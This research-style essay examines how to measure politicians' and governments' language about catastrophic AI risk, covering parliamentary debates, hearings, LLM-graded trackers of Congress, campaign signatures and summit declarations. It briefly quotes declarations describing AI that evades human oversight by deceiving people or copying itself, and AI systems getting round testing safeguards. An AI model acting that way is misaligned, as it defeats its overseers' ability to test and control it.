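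Counts also depend on the search phrase. On 26 January 2026 the House of Lords held a question session on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the text of Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), speakers always say "AI" rather than "artificial intelligence". Under Stanford's rule, the session would count only if somebody used the full phrase in other business that day.

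Stanford HAI also found that countries whose legislatures discussed AI more had generally passed more AI laws, although Belgium, Portugal and Russia did not fit the pattern. Spain had 1,200 mentions from 2016 to 2024 and 11 laws, while Russia had 20 laws. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a different database for the G20 countries' laws, and its total for Russia is only five, even though it covers one more year. Russia may have looked like an exception only because of how Stanford HAI first counted its laws. The policy chapter of the 2026 edition has no new figures for legislative mentions, so the comparison stops at 2024.

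### Who describes AI as a threat

Chueri and Törnberg also had the model record whether each speech about AI and work described a threat, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted done. Of the responses speakers mentioned, 55.2 per cent were support for and investment in AI, 21.8 per cent regulation and restriction, 20.6 per cent training and 2.3 per cent compensation for workers. Among speeches with a clear diagnosis, about nine in ten from the radical left described a threat, while roughly 80 to 86 per cent of those from liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties described an opportunity.

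"Threat" here means a threat to workers. Just over half of this material concerned lost jobs and income, and another fifth concerned control in the workplace, such as employers' use of algorithms to monitor staff. Politicians who raise workplace control fear that AI will give some people too much control over others, which is a different fear from nobody being able to control AI.

The most useful finding for a study of catastrophic-risk language is that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity and to favour investment. Opposition parties leaned towards describing it as a threat and favouring regulation. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for party family, country and year. As a possible explanation, they suggest that governments have to answer for economic growth and modernising public services, but they do not claim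 that taking office causes a party to change its tone.

If catastrophic-risk language follows the same pattern, most of the people using it will be unable to pass laws on their own. That would weaken any link between the language and policy, even if the speakers were sincere. It would also make trends harder to measure across elections, because a party that had warned about AI in opposition might say less about it after winning. The count would then fall although nobody had become less worried.

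A researcher could test this by copying Chueri and Törnberg's design. For each party in each country and year, their main statistical model takes the number of speeches that contain a given frame and the number that could have contained it. From these it estimates *p*, the probability that a speech contains the frame:

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + year + party family + country + individual party

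The left-hand side is the log-odds, which lets the effects on the right add up without pushing *p* below 0 or above 1. The model treats the country and individual-party effects as draws from common distributions, which pulls the estimates for parties with few speeches towards the average. This matters when the language being measured is rare, because a party with two speeches on AI, one of them about extinction, would otherwise have an estimated rate of 50%.

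To measure catastrophic-risk language, a researcher would mainly need to ask the language model a different question. Recoding the 19,411 candidate speeches should take little work, because Gemini did the original coding in two days in July 2026, and Chueri and Törnberg promise to release their data and code on publication. Their comparison groups speakers by whether their party is in government, but a study of policy influence should separate ministers from backbenchers who may be pressing them to act.

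### Witnesses and senators

Chueri and Törnberg's corpus leaves out committee hearings. Stanford HAI counted the witnesses at AI-related hearings in Congress and found 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13 per cent in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37 per cent in the one that began in 2025, while government's share fell from 35 to 10 per cent. Stanford HAI describes industry as the largest group, though the "other" category, which includes civil society and non-profits, made up 38 per cent.

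These figures show that committees became much more interested in AI after ChatGPT appeared, but they don't cover what anyone said about it. The researchers sorted the witnesses into twelve subject areas, including national security, health and general AI governance, but none is specific to catastrophic risk.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings had 21 witnesses and produced 15 hours of recordings. She used thematic analysis, marking passages of about three lines and grouping them under recurring ideas, and did not count words.

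The witnesses included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, executives from IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia, academics, news publishers and a state election official. Leach writes that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, which does not match her own list of 21. The list labels eight people simply as tech industry and five others as having a present or past tie to it. One of the five is Yoshua Bengio, an academic who had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, so a study that treated his testimony as the industry's view would misrepresent him and the industry.

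Even by the lower figure, industry's share in these six hearings was 38 per cent (eight of 21). Stanford HAI counted 27 per cent across all AI hearings in the same Congress, so these six were not typical.

Leach found that senators repeated three ideas that industry witnesses often voiced: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead to protect American values. When witnesses hedged, senators tended to drop the hedges. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

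Catastrophe is not among Leach's three ideas, but this is only weak evidence that it didn't come up in the hearings. She looked for beliefs that rest on faith in technological progress or on the industry's idea of the public interest, and warnings of disaster fit neither description well. Some of her quotations do contain such warnings. Altman feared that his industry could "cause significant harm to the world", and Blumenthal thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.

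Blumenthal nevertheless dismissed a pause in development, saying "I don't think it's going to happen" and comparing the situation to a gold rush. Officials can take a warning seriously without supporting the most drastic remedy. If many legislators think as he did, warnings could become much more common before anyone tried to stop AI development, though legislators might still support milder rules.

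Leach argues that senators pick up their understanding of AI from industry, but the order of events does not always support her. She quotes Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, as saying that "The AI genie is already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Both men may have used a common expression. A study of whether advocates' warnings spread to officials would face the same problem, so it would need to record who used each phrase and when.

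In *C-QUERI*, Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025) built much of what such a study would need, including a dataset of 16,130 congressional hearings over about 20 years. They split each transcript wherever a new speaker's name appeared and matched the names against official records of members and witnesses. They then trained a classifier to tell questions from answers. Congressional transcripts do not mark which is which, so the training data came mostly from Reddit discussions in which people answer questions from the public. In a test on real hearings, the classifier was right about 87 per cent of the time, and most of its errors involved questions.

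Separating members from witnesses does not settle what the members meant. Rudra and colleagues point out that a question such as "Isn't it true that your agency failed to act?" is really an accusation. Similarly, a senator who asks a witness whether AI could kill everyone might be stating a fear, inviting reassurance, or asking because he doesn't know.

The researchers used the dataset to test whether a model could guess a questioner's party from the wording of the question. With people's names removed from the text, the model was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 52 per cent for always guessing the more common party. Accuracy rose to 92 per cent when the names were left in, evidently because the model had learned to associate names with parties. Anyone using a model to label catastrophic-risk language should therefore remove the names first.

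The party signal also varied by committee. The model beat the simple guess by about seven percentage points in the Judiciary committees but by less than half a point in the Senate's commerce and science committee. The parties could likewise differ in how they talk about AI risk in one committee but not in another.

C-QUERI is not about AI, and it contains only transcripts that were available by April 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Extending it to recent hearings would be slow, because official transcripts come out between two months and two years after a hearing. A researcher who wanted to know whether speeches preceded bills in 2026 would have to use unofficial transcripts or wait.

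### Warnings in the British Parliament

British debates are easier to follow, because Hansard publishes them quickly and names each speaker. On 10 December 2025 members of the House of Commons debated AI safety for about ninety minutes in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they cannot vote on the topic. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent member, opened the debate and promised to cover "the good, the bad and the potential end of the world". The copy of Hansard at Parallel Parliament (2025) shows 20 members speaking, besides the chair. Four obvious search terms give these results:

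| Term | Uses | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| "extinction" | 3 | Mohamed |
| "existential" | 3 | Mohamed (2), Ben Spencer (1) |
| "superintelligence" | 7 | Mohamed (3), Ben Lake (3), Victoria Collins (1) |
| "loss of control" | 0 | Nobody |

Only four of the 20 speakers used any of the terms, even though the debate opened with talk of the end of the world. Most of the others talked about chatbots and mental health, deepfakes, fraud, copyright or bias against women. Counting the whole debate as catastrophic-risk language would therefore seriously exaggerate how much speakers used it.

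The table contains false matches and omissions. Of the 13 matches, two come from the title of a book whose author Mohamed thanked and two from experts he quoted. The search misses his own statement that developers "may lose control of the AI systems they create", one hyphenated "super-intelligence" and two uses of "ASI". A fifth speaker, the Labour member Neil Duncan-Jordan, used "ASI" once.

The four terms are an even worse guide to what the speakers wanted. Lake, of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, asked for a global prohibition on superintelligence until people can understand and control it. Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, acknowledged that others had raised an existential risk to humanity, but argued that it would be naive to expect hostile states to obey international rules and that Britain must develop its own capabilities "at speed". Anneliese Dodds, a Labour member, used none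 of the four terms, yet made one of the afternoon's most specific proposals, compulsory testing of frontier models before release.

The minister, Kanishka Narayan, used none of the terms either. He said the AI Security Institute had tested over 30 advanced models and that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. When asked about an AI bill, he said the government does not speculate on legislation. None of the four members who used the terms belonged to the governing party. This fits the difference between government and opposition in Chueri and Törnberg's data, though a single debate is weak evidence.

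Campaigners were visibly involved in the debate. Mohamed thanked two people from PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems, for helping him prepare, and urged every member to read its briefing. Another member noticed people from ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, in the public gallery. Such contact is one way for advocates' vocabulary to reach Hansard without passing through the news, though it does not show that the groups changed anyone's mind.

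ControlAI also helped with a speech in the House of Lords four weeks later. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. In his question he quoted the warning by Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, of "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems". He quoted it again in his speech (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026), but left out the words "potential future". McCallum had said he was not describing Hollywood scenarios, but Fairfax recommended the film *Ex Machina*, in which an AI prevents people from switching it off.

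Fairfax wanted the government to declare superintelligence an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and promote an international ban. McCallum's warning gave these demands the authority of the security service, although the words Fairfax quoted mention neither extinction nor a ban.

On 26 January the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath also quoted McCallum's sentence, this time keeping the words "potential future". He added a warning from the AI Security Institute about a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" in the worst case. A simple count would show three appearances of McCallum's warning in the Lords that month, but they involve two speakers and one original source. Peers were still quoting the warning about three months after McCallum gave it, which is some evidence that such language can outlast the news coverage. In Fairfax's case, however, a campaign group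 had helped to keep it in circulation.

The minister who answered Hunt, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, said that people disagree about whether superintelligence is achievable and that the government would "remain vigilant". Unlike Narayan, she used the word "superintelligence" several times, but in answer to a question about it. Ministers' use of such terms can therefore rise just because more members ask about them.

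The speaker names in Westminster Brief's copy of this exchange are off by one, so the passage quoting McCallum and the AI Security Institute appears under the minister's title. The mistake is clear from the text, because the speaker thanks the minister for her answer and a later questioner credits Lord Hunt with the point about working with other countries. An automated count by speaker that relied on these labels would wrongly record a government minister as warning Parliament of a catastrophic loss of control.

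## Scoring individual politicians by what they have said

Counting speeches gives the most weight to the politicians who talk the most. Several people have instead graded politicians individually, using whatever statements about AI they could find from each. A researcher can later use these grades to check whether the politicians who gave warnings also acted on them. But someone has to reduce years of remarks to a single score, and graders so far have asked different questions, so their scores measure different things.

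### Letting language models grade Congress

In *What Washington Says About AGI*, Zephaniah Roe (2026) used two language models to grade every member of Congress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then scored how seriously the member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. It also scored the member's concern about existential risk and focus on competition with China.

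Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and Roe left them off the charts. That was the right choice, because a member who has said nothing may be unworried, uninterested or just cautious.

The China scale shows how much a score depends on the scale's wording. Members got 0 if they did not mention China or thought it irrelevant, 50 if it was one consideration among several, and 100 if it was the only one and they treated the AI race as a serious concern. The score therefore reflects how exclusively members talk about China, not how much they worry about it. A senator who feared both Chinese dominance and human extinction would get about 50, while one whose only recorded remark on AI was about beating China could get 100. For existential risk, Roe told the model to reserve the top of the scale for people who see a risk to humanity and "not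 just the US".

GPT-4o can assign probability to several scores for the same member, so Roe averaged the possible scores, weighting each by its probability. If the model gave a 70 per cent chance to a score of 90 and 30 per cent to a score of 30, the member would get 72. This makes the scores steadier, but a 72 could mean either that the member is fairly worried or that the model split its probability between two very different readings of the same quotes.

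Roe concluded that roughly 20 members take AGI seriously and that this is not a partisan matter. The post names ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent, but their concerns look much more partisan in Roe's notes beside the names. Seven of the 21 worried only or mainly about losing the AI race, and six of them were Republicans. Roe judged the other 14 at least possibly concerned about safety, including nine Democrats and four Republicans.

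Even 14 is a generous count of members who fear catastrophe. Roe noted that Senator Chris Murphy was more focused on lost jobs and "spiritual impacts", and gave Representative Dan Crenshaw only a "maybe". The evidence quoted for Senator Josh Hawley is his remark that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". That remark is hostile to the technology but doesn't mention extinction or loss of control.

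Roe acknowledged that AI wrote much of the code, that politicians change their minds, and that the scores are "pretty noisy", but thought they held far more signal than noise. Roe checked every quote in the post and many of the others, found few errors, and agreed with a reader that a second round of checking would help. One chart seemed to show that moderates worry less about existential risk than members at either extreme. Roe suspected that the pattern was real but had no strong evidence. Another reader pointed out that Congress has few moderates and few members who worry about extinction, so hardly any would be both even if the two traits were unrelated.

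Ten months later, Oz Amram's *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (2026) built on Roe's work through AI Risk Record, a website Amram planned to update weekly. Claude again did the initial grading, this time using letter grades. By Amram's count, 42 senators and 120 House members of the Congress that meets in January 2027 have earned an A or a B, the grades for statements that take catastrophic risk seriously.

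Amram then checked nearly every senator's grade, but he checked the House less thoroughly. The gap between 42 per cent of senators and 28 per cent of representatives could come partly from this difference in checking, or from senators having more chances to speak in public. He made only "a few tweaks" to the Senate grades, so the House total is probably not far wrong either, unless Claude was less accurate for members with fewer public statements.

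Amram gave Senator Chris Van Hollen an A, citing, among other statements, "Frontier AI models pose risks for all of humanity today." A dictionary built around "extinction" and "existential" would miss that sentence. A strict coder might also reject it because it does not specify the risks. Amram also records members' positions on four safety policies, which helps distinguish what they fear from what they want done.

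A similar tracker, DConAI, appeared at about the same time. Amram says it covers more topics and charts support over time, but he thinks its makers have done less human checking than he has. Roe recalled that it collects posts from Twitter (now X), as Amram's does. The charts could be its most useful part if the makers know when each statement was made and search equally hard in every period. Amram has approached them about merging the projects. That would save work, but older and newer scores in both trackers would no longer be comparable unless somebody regraded the older statements by the new rules.

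### Why 20 and 162 do not show growth

Amram's two totals add up to 162, compared with Roe's 20 ten months earlier. The two counts differ in almost every respect, so the difference is not reliable evidence of an eightfold rise.

| | Roe | Amram |
|---|---|---|
| Published | January 2026 | November 2026 |
| Members graded | The Congress then sitting | The Congress that meets in January 2027 |
| Question | Does the member take AGI seriously? | Has the member made statements that take catastrophic risk seriously? |
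| Threshold | No stated cut-off | A grade of A or B |
| Source of the words | Web search | Includes posts on X |
| Human checking | All quotes in the post, some of the scores | Nearly all senators, fewer House members |
| Result | About 20 | 162 |

Roe's list and Amram's grades are based on different questions, which is enough to rule out a comparison. Representative Nancy Mace is on Roe's list because she takes AGI seriously, although Roe notes that her only concern is losing to China. She could stay on that list without earning a B from Amram. Conversely, a member could fear an engineered pandemic without believing that AGI is near. Including posts on X also gives each member more chances to qualify, since members post far more often than they give speeches about AI.

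A count of everyone who has ever given a warning also tends to grow even when warnings become no more common. If 5 per cent of the 535 voting members of Congress, about 27 people chosen at random each half-year, warned of catastrophe, about 142 members would have done so at least once after three years. In practice the same people repeat their warnings, so the count grows more slowly. Representative Brad Sherman, who is on Roe's list, had already compared engineered intelligence with nuclear weapons in a 2007 speech.

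Some of the rise is probably real. Between the two gradings, people inside Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity, and Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported alarm among members that September. To measure the rise, someone could apply Amram's rubric to the members who sit in both Congresses, scoring their statements from before January 2026 separately from those made since.

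### When a politician's office objects

In June 2026 Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported that she had classified members of Congress as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed, using public statements and AI bills she had collected by hand. She usually classified members who sponsored bills for more safeguards as critical and those who argued for deregulation as positive. She found enough material on 256 members and emailed them all to ask whether they agreed with their classification. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements.

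In her final figures, nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats were critical, while fewer than 15 per cent of either party took the opposite view. These figures don't measure concern about catastrophe in particular, because a member could be critical over privacy, electricity bills or jobs.

Mathur's first version put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group. After her email, anxious press staff called and wrote to say that "critical" was too simple, and she moved those members to "mixed". The dozen make up about nine per cent of the 134 Democrats in her data. If she had not moved them, roughly 68 per cent of Democrats would have been rated critical, almost matching the share of Republicans rated positive. Few others objected. One Democrat disputed being called positive, and one Republican's aide wrote to say that the member was very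 positive, not mixed.

Representative Dave Min was one of those who moved. At a roundtable earlier in the year, he had said of AI's effects, "I fear that we're going to have a revolution on our hands." His reply to Mathur began with "tremendous innovation that is exciting in so many ways" before turning to safety and jobs. The two statements don't contradict each other, since he mentions serious problems in both, but he (or his staff) changed the emphasis once the reply could affect how he was labeled.

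It is hard to say which version a tracker should use. The roundtable remark may have been heated, while the office wrote its reply knowing that a reporter was about to publish a category. Mathur was open about how subjective her sorting was, but by overwriting the first label she mixed what members had said with what description their offices would accept. When one party's offices object more often than the other's, as happened here, the corrections change the apparent gap between the parties.

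A politician could also share a worry about AI and still have a strategic motive not to voice it. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that an aide to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, built an AI program that read 114,647 posts, mostly by House members and journalists. After a former Anthropic researcher issued a public warning in September 2026, the program suggested that Jeffries avoid echoing the researcher's concerns, given the company's donations to Democrats. Jeffries's office says that he did not know about the program and never used its material, so the episode is not evidence about his own reasons for what he says, but it shows how such a motive could arise.

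### Signatures that campaigners ask for

Since late 2024, staff at ControlAI, the British group that helped Lord Fairfax with his speech, have briefed politicians individually and asked them to sign its *Campaign Statement*. The first sentence states that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The rest states that specialised AI is useful, that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and that Britain should deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

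The extinction sentence only reports what others have said, while the signatories themselves assert a threat to security and a need for regulation. A peer who doubts that AI could kill everyone could therefore sign in good conscience. Quoting the experts is a deliberate tactic. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez, the ControlAI adviser who gave the briefings, explains that if she simply tells politicians that AI could cause extinction, she has to prove it, whereas a list of famous names makes them take notice.

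The campaign had 125 signatures by 5 May 2026, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they disclose. Ninety-three of the signatories sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 7 per cent of the 650 MPs had signed. The other 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

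About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting, up from one in three in García Martínez's count of May 2025. Neither figure measures how many British politicians fear AI, because those who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email.

Early signatures also made later ones easier to get. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that the first few were the hardest. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, more constituents wrote in, and members found it easier to join people they trusted. The number of signatures could therefore grow faster even if private opinion were changing slowly.

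Signatures have some advantages over speeches as data. Everyone endorses the same words, so researchers don't have to code each statement, and the names are public. Staff and MPs told ControlAI at the outset that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". More than 100 politicians did, which is good evidence that the word was less damaging than insiders thought.

Measuring concern by signatures can also identify different politicians than searching their speeches does. Of the four members who used any of the four search terms in the Commons debate of December 2025, only Ben Lake is on ControlAI's list. Iqbal Mohamed, the only speaker to say "extinction", is not on it. Anneliese Dodds is on the list but used none of the terms in the debate.

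A signature also doesn't show a politician's other priorities. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer, is leading the campaign in Parliament. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her on both the existential threat and Britain "being left behind when it comes to AI development". Asked what success would look like, she named serious investment in British AI as well as formal recognition of the danger.

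The number of politicians who sign a statement depends heavily on what it asks for. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on building superintelligence, which the government declined to do (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The 125 supporters include 32 members of devolved legislatures, so the closer comparison is between the remaining 93 and the letter's 70 or more signatories. Even that difference doesn't show how many supporters were unwilling to back a ban, because some people may have signed only the letter.

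lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Friends of the Earth got 412 MPs behind a climate law by means of an early day motion, which amounts to adding one's name to a list. Pro-Palestinian campaigners signed up 1,152 local councillors in about two months with an online form. The two authors rate ControlAI's request as a "high" commitment, level with the councillors' pledge and a little above the climate campaign. That seems generous where Labour members are concerned, since they were asking their own government to keep a manifesto promise.

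ControlAI chose the subject and wording of the statement that members signed, and largely chose when they signed it, whereas a member who raises extinction unprompted makes all three choices. A jump in signatures one month may only mean that ControlAI's staff held more meetings. Researchers should keep signatures in a separate series from speeches, and note where a campaigner helped with a speech.

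### A better design

A more reliable tracker would begin with quotes instead of people. Each entry would contain the exact words, the date, the source and whatever prompted the remark, such as a reporter's question or a campaigner's text. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) already uses much of this format to list the technology investigations that members of Congress say they will pursue, giving a date, speaker, link and verbatim quote for each.

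The researchers would search the same sources for every member and record how much text they searched, to distinguish members who avoid the subject from those who rarely speak at all. If an office objected to a grade, they would add its reply as a new dated entry and leave the old one unchanged.

Two coders would grade each quote blind, and a language model could do a first pass if the researchers checked its grades against the coders'. Because letter grades have an order, a disagreement between A and D matters more than one between A and B, and a weighted Cohen's kappa penalises it more.

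The researchers would write the rubric in advance, then keep it, the search method and the version of any language model unchanged. If the developer withdrew that model, the researchers would have to rescore the old quotes with its replacement. Otherwise a stricter or more lenient model could make it appear that members of Congress had changed their views.

They would repeat the exercise on fixed dates, perhaps every January and July, and grade only what members had said since the previous wave. A member who stopped warning would then drop out of the count. Following the same people also allows a simple test for change. Suppose that 400 members appear in two waves, and that 40 of them start warning of catastrophe while 15 stop. McNemar's test ignores the 345 who did not change and compares the other two groups:

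(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) ≈ 11.4

If members were equally likely to start and to stop, chance would produce a figure above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so 11.4 would be good evidence of a real rise.

The first wave should cover the months before 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Roe found that most of the members who worried most about existential risk were Democrats, but Democrats were then in the minority, and in Chueri and Törnberg's data, opposition parties seem more inclined to describe AI as a threat. If returning Democrats warn less once they run the committees, while Republicans warn more, that would suggest that being out of power matters as well as party. The test would be imperfect because Democrats will still face a Republican president.

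## Comparing declarations, executive orders and leaders' speeches

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies agreed to the Paris Call, a declaration on the safety of advanced AI. The French presidency's English version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), calls for immediate results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), has the same list without "verification".

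Verification means checking that others keep their promises, and a government can accept everything else in an agreement and still refuse it, so the word may have been left out deliberately. It may also have been left out by accident. Canada's page seems to have gone up about an hour before the French one, so it could preserve an earlier draft, although staff edited it that evening without adding the word. Canada had also signed a call in September for an international institution able to "enable verification". Only the negotiators could confirm the reason, and a researcher would not know to ask them without comparing the two versions directly, because one word in about 880 would barely change a word count.

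### Few texts, many authors

A count of parliamentary speeches covers thousands of texts by hundreds of people, so odd phrasings tend to cancel out. Joint declarations and presidential orders on AI are few enough for one person to read them all. Diplomats negotiate a declaration phrase by phrase, and government lawyers clear an order before the president signs it, so a single added word can result from a long argument.

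A declaration tends to contain only what its most reluctant signatory will accept, because any government can refuse to sign. Its wording therefore doesn't reflect the average opinion of the signatories. A group that includes both the United States and China will usually settle for vaguer language than a handful of like-minded countries. When the wording gets stronger from one declaration to the next, the governments may have become more worried, or the reluctant ones may have stayed away.

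Counting is still possible, with an adjustment for length:

uses per 1,000 words = 1,000 × uses / total words

The table below applies this to three declarations. The oldest is *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), from the summit Britain hosted that November. The others are the Paris Call and the September 2026 call, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The counts leave out headings and lists of signatories.

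| Text | Words (about) | "frontier" | "frontier" per 1,000 words | "catastrophic" | "loss of control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 1,135 | 8 | 7.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 240 | 2 | 8.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 880 | 6 | 6.8 | 0 | 1 |

None of the three documents contains "existential" or "extinction". The rates for "frontier" are less stable than they look, because they are based on few uses. One more use in the September call would have raised its rate from 8.3 to 12.5. Two of the six uses in the Paris Call are in the names of other documents, and excluding those two lowers its rate to 4.5.

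The way the texts use the word "frontier" has changed more than how often they use it. The Bletchley Declaration put the word in quotation marks and explained it. A text from three years later says "Frontier models transcend national borders" without explaining the term.

An index that added the last two columns together would score Bletchley and the Paris Call at one each, hiding the change from "catastrophic" in the first to "loss of control" in the second. The Bletchley text had already expressed concern about control in 2023, but in milder terms. It refers twice to "issues of control", once in connection with "alignment with human intent".

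### The summit texts, passage by passage

| Text | On severe harm | On control | Notable absences at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "unintended issues of control" | No leading AI power |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | "severe risks" | AI able to "evade human oversight" | China |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Nothing concrete | Nothing concrete | US, UK |
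| Call for Control, September 2026 | "serious risks to safety and security" | "human direction, oversight and control" | US, China, UK, France, Japan, India |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | "large-scale damages" | "loss of control" | US, China |

The Bletchley sentence is the strongest statement about harm in the table, and both the United States and China accepted it. It warns of "potential" for catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. Because it does not mention deaths, a strict coder could reasonably leave it out, but one who takes "catastrophic" at face value would include it. The commitments that follow are much weaker than the warning. The signatories resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", and accept that their approaches may differ.

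Six months later in Seoul, ministers wrote of "severe risks" but said more about how they might arise. They described AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, and AI that escapes oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The second example describes a loss of control without using the phrase. China took part in the meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement. Sixteen companies signed separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the Paris Call later cited by name.

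The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 departed from those of earlier summits. According to Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary*, it contains nothing concrete about AI risks or safety and does not mention the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley. Knott also quotes the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark, who complained that the statement "completely ignores" the consensus reached at Bletchley on smarter-than-human AI.

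*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the organisers had "excised" discussion of risk from the summit, and that companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city. In the opening address, delegates were told that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. At the summit, Ursula von der Leyen, who had read out the extinction statement in 2023, announced a €200 billion investment fund for European AI.

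The summits' names also changed, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. "Safe and trusted AI" was one of seven working themes in New Delhi. The host chooses the name and agenda before anyone negotiates the text, so both are better evidence of the host's priorities than of the attending countries'.

France allows a closer comparison because Emmanuel Macron hosted meetings in both February 2025 and November 2026. The declaration from the second meeting names "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". In it, developers promise mechanisms to shut down their models, even during training. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Macron himself spoke of "real risks to our collective security". The language changed markedly under one president, but the two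 meetings had different purposes. The 2025 summit covered AI as a whole and sought as many signatures as possible, while the 2026 meeting was about the safety of the most advanced models.

Stronger vocabulary does not always come with stronger demands. The Paris Call uses stronger catastrophic-risk language than the September call but asks less of companies on testing. The September call never uses the phrase "loss of control", yet it asks for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". In the Paris Call, which does use the phrase, developers agree to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". Its demands are most likely weaker because companies signed it and did not sign the September call. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call lacks teeth,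 and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

The September call also attributes its gravest claim to others, reporting that "leading scientists and executives are warning" that AI development could outpace the ability to manage it. Its signatories state directly that AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards and broken into real systems.

### Who signed, and which version

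Lists of signatories are often wrong or out of date. The Canadian page for the Paris Call lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and Stanciuc gives the same six. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch foreign ministry published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

The Canadian page says that the declaration was still open to endorsements, so the longer list could be newer. But a day later, Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had called for closer cooperation but had not signed the declaration. The Dutch list also leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese company that appears on the Canadian one. Somebody may have confused the company with the Japanese government,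 though that would not explain the other two additions. The safest dataset entry would list six governments as confirmed and three as disputed, with the date of each list.

The September call has a smaller discrepancy. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the European Commission. The Finnish president's website lists 21 national leaders from 20 countries, because it includes both Finland's president and its prime minister. Another country may have joined within a day, or Stanciuc may have counted people instead of countries. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, which arguably commits those governments less than their leaders' signatures would.

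The list of countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration has changed since the November 2023 summit. New Zealand joined in October 2024, and the British government last updated the page in February 2025. Researchers who date the current list to November 2023 will wrongly include New Zealand, so they need to save dated copies of each page.

It is harder to interpret a country's failure to sign a declaration than its signature, because countries decline for different reasons. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), 58 countries signed the statement at the 2025 Paris summit, including China and India but not the United States or the United Kingdom. US vice-president JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The British government objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently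 address harder questions about national security.

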